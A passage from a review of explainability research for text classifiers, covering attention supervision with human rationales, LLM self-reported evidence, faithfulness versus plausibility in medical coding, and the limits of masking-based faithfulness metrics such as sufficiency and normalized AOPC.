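Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, added a control that earlier studies lacked. They trained attention to match either the human marks or the same number of randomly chosen tokens, avoiding marked ones where possible. Random tokens often improved classification about as much as human marks. On SST, for example, BERT's F1 was 0.89 with ordinary training, 0.92 with human marks and 0.90 with random tokens under one version of the training loss. Training on human marks raised attention's agreement with people from 0.49 to 0.83 (chance is 0.5), but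 SHAP's agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.61, the same as after training on random tokens.

The researchers suspect that either target prevents overfitting by adding noise. When they shuffled the labels, leaving no real pattern to learn, ordinary models began to memorize the training data, but models with an attention target did not.

Human marks did help when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and edited the punctuation in some of them, so that positive reviews had only exclamation marks and negative ones only question marks. With this shortcut in 75% of the training reviews, ordinary BERT had an F1 of 0.55 on unedited reviews. Training its attention on human marks raised this to 0.83, while training it on random tokens raised it only to 0.57. The benefit varied with the loss function, and the model still relied on the shortcut, with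 an F1 of just 0.01 when the test reviews had the punctuation reversed.

The SHAP scores looked much the same after this improvement, although the change in BERT's predictions shows that the marks had changed which evidence it depended on. This weakens the argument that a classifier's reasoning must be unchanged whenever the scores from other attribution methods are unchanged. It doesn't overturn Ferreira and colleagues' conclusion, because the scores from their other methods did change when the training forced a larger shift in evidence. But those methods could still miss a small shift.

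### Evidence that a model states itself

Large language models can also list the words that support their answers. Brandl and Eberle asked their four models to do this after each correct classification and compared the lists with human rationales. The table gives the range of Cohen's kappa across the models.

| Task | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of short English film comments | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
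| News: excessive overtime | 0.21–0.48 |
| News: physical and sexual violence | 0.27–0.41 |
| News: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19–0.27 |
| News: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12–0.17 |
| Evidence for and against climate claims | 0.12–0.24 |

The four news tasks use the same collection of articles about forced labor, averaging 945 tokens, so length can't explain the differences between them. The researchers suggest that keywords do. Articles about overtime contain words like "hours", while signs that an employer exploited someone's vulnerability can be spread over a whole story. Gemma 3 had some of the highest agreement with human evidence on the news tasks despite its low accuracy, although the comparison included only its correct answers.

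Masking the models' stated evidence affected the prediction at least as much as masking human rationales did, especially among the first 10% of tokens removed. The stated evidence also did better than relevance propagation and Input×Gradient, but that comparison favored it. The stated words were unranked, so Brandl and Eberle searched for the order of removal that lowered the prediction fastest, while the attribution methods' tokens were removed in the order each method ranked them. Removing the stated words in random order had a weaker effect. The lists evidently contain influential words, but a fairer test would apply the same search to the top-scored tokens of each attribution method.

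Even an influential list doesn't show that the model used it to reach the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) compares this to people, who can give convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly manipulated. Human rationales are similarly limited as a record of how annotators chose their labels, and are better understood as justifications that other people accept.

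### Faithful evidence or recognizable evidence

Wrong predictions are the main reason to put faithfulness first. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a method should explain incorrect predictions just as well as correct ones, but human marks justify only the correct label. However, *QUACKIE* (2020) points out that leaving out the wrong predictions would give each classifier a different set of test examples, because classifiers make different mistakes.

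Edin and colleagues add that when a classifier is wrong or depends on irrelevant words, an explanation can look plausible only if it does not reflect how the classifier reached its output. Researchers who choose methods for their agreement with people may therefore favor methods that hide errors. Edin and colleagues recommend making attribution methods more faithful and, separately, making classifiers reason more like people. Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest that the second change can reduce accuracy, at least when training forces classifiers to match people.

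A medical coder can check a suggested code against the record, so the coder mainly needs to find the passage that supports it. A highlight on a comma would be useless for this, even if it were perfectly faithful because the model stores the diagnosis there.

If the coder only needed to find the passage, however, an attribution method would be unnecessary. A search tool could look for the code's official description without access to the classifier. *The Anatomy of Evidence* found that most descriptions had little overlap with the marked evidence, but some, such as the one for snoring, matched it closely. A separate model trained to find evidence could cover more of the other codes.

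Faithful attribution can also help a coder reject a wrong suggestion. Suppose a classifier suggests hypertension because the patient takes an ACE inhibitor, which the doctor prescribed for heart failure. Highlighting the drug would show the coder why the suggestion appeared and make it easy to reject. A method that always selected the most convincing words might instead highlight "hypertension" in the family history, and a hurried coder might accept the code. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues cite an experiment in which incorrect explanations persuaded physicians to accept an incorrect diagnosis.

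MDACE can't measure this risk because it has no marked evidence for wrong suggestions. *The Anatomy of Evidence* recommends at least reporting the number of wrong suggestions. A better test would give coders a mix of right and wrong suggestions and measure how often each kind of highlight led them to accept a wrong one. High agreement on correct codes would then count in a method's favor only if coders also rejected the wrong codes.

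### What masking scores leave open

Putting faithfulness first requires a way to measure it, and masking tests measure it only roughly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can change with the task and model.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) formally defines sufficiency using only two outputs of the model, and nothing that happens inside it. Any selection that keeps the score high therefore passes, whatever the reason.

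Carton and colleagues give an extreme case. Their classifier labeled the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." as containing no personal attack, and the human rationale was empty because there was no attack to mark. This empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 on their scale, where 1 is best, simply because the classifier also predicts "no attack" for an empty text. They therefore measure how much better a rationale does than no text at all:

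$$\frac{\text{Suff}(\text{rationale})-\text{Suff}(\text{empty})}{1-\text{Suff}(\text{empty})}$$

After this correction, rationales for comments without attacks were barely better than an empty text.

Comparisons between models have a further problem, because the highest possible AOPC differs from model to model. One reason is the way a model combines its evidence. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues illustrate this with two more small models of four inputs, all equal to 1:

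$$f_{\text{or}}=0.7\,(x_1\lor x_2)+0.3\,(x_3\lor x_4),\qquad f_{\text{and}}=0.7\,(x_1\land x_2)+0.3\,(x_3\land x_4)$$

In the first model, either input of a pair is enough. Removing $x_1$ therefore changes nothing, removing $x_2$ as well lowers the output by 0.7, and only the fourth removal brings the total fall to 1. The average fall over the four removals is $(0+0.7+0.7+1)/4=0.6$, and no other order gives a higher average. In the second model, both inputs of a pair are required, so removing $x_1$ and then $x_3$ already brings the output to zero. The highest possible average is 0.925.

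The first model resembles the film reviews, where the marks are redundant, and the second resembles e-SNLI, where they depend on each other. So comprehensiveness should tend to be lower on reviews, even for a perfect attribution.

Normalized AOPC estimates the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could reach for a given model and text, then rescales the score:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lowest}}{\text{highest}-\text{lowest}}$$

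Trying every order is impossible for all but the shortest texts, so a search keeps only the few most promising ones at each step. The correction can greatly change how models compare. For news-topic classifiers, the rankings of models by comprehensiveness before and after normalization had a rank correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.90 for the rankings of attribution methods. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared uncorrected scores across models.

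The problem therefore mainly affects comparisons between training methods. In their coding study, Edin and colleagues warn against comparing such scores across models. They also report that sufficiency, where lower is better, was twice as high for the supervised model with attention as for a model trained with token masking and explained by AttInGrad. Some of that gap may come from the models rather than the attributions.

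Normalization is slow on long texts because the number of forward passes grows with the square of the length. With a narrow search, a 512-token text took about ten minutes on an A100 GPU. At the same speed per pass, a 6,000-token hospital record would take about 23 hours for a single code. Some classifiers also need a search 200 times as wide to give stable results.

Rescaling doesn't solve the problems that arise within one model. Masked texts can be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange, not because evidence is missing. Retraining the classifier on partial texts, as Carton and colleagues did, adds such input to the training data, but the test then measures a new classifier, which may use different evidence from the original. Other researchers object that a masking test is itself a kind of attribution method, so a good score may only mean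 that the two methods are similar.
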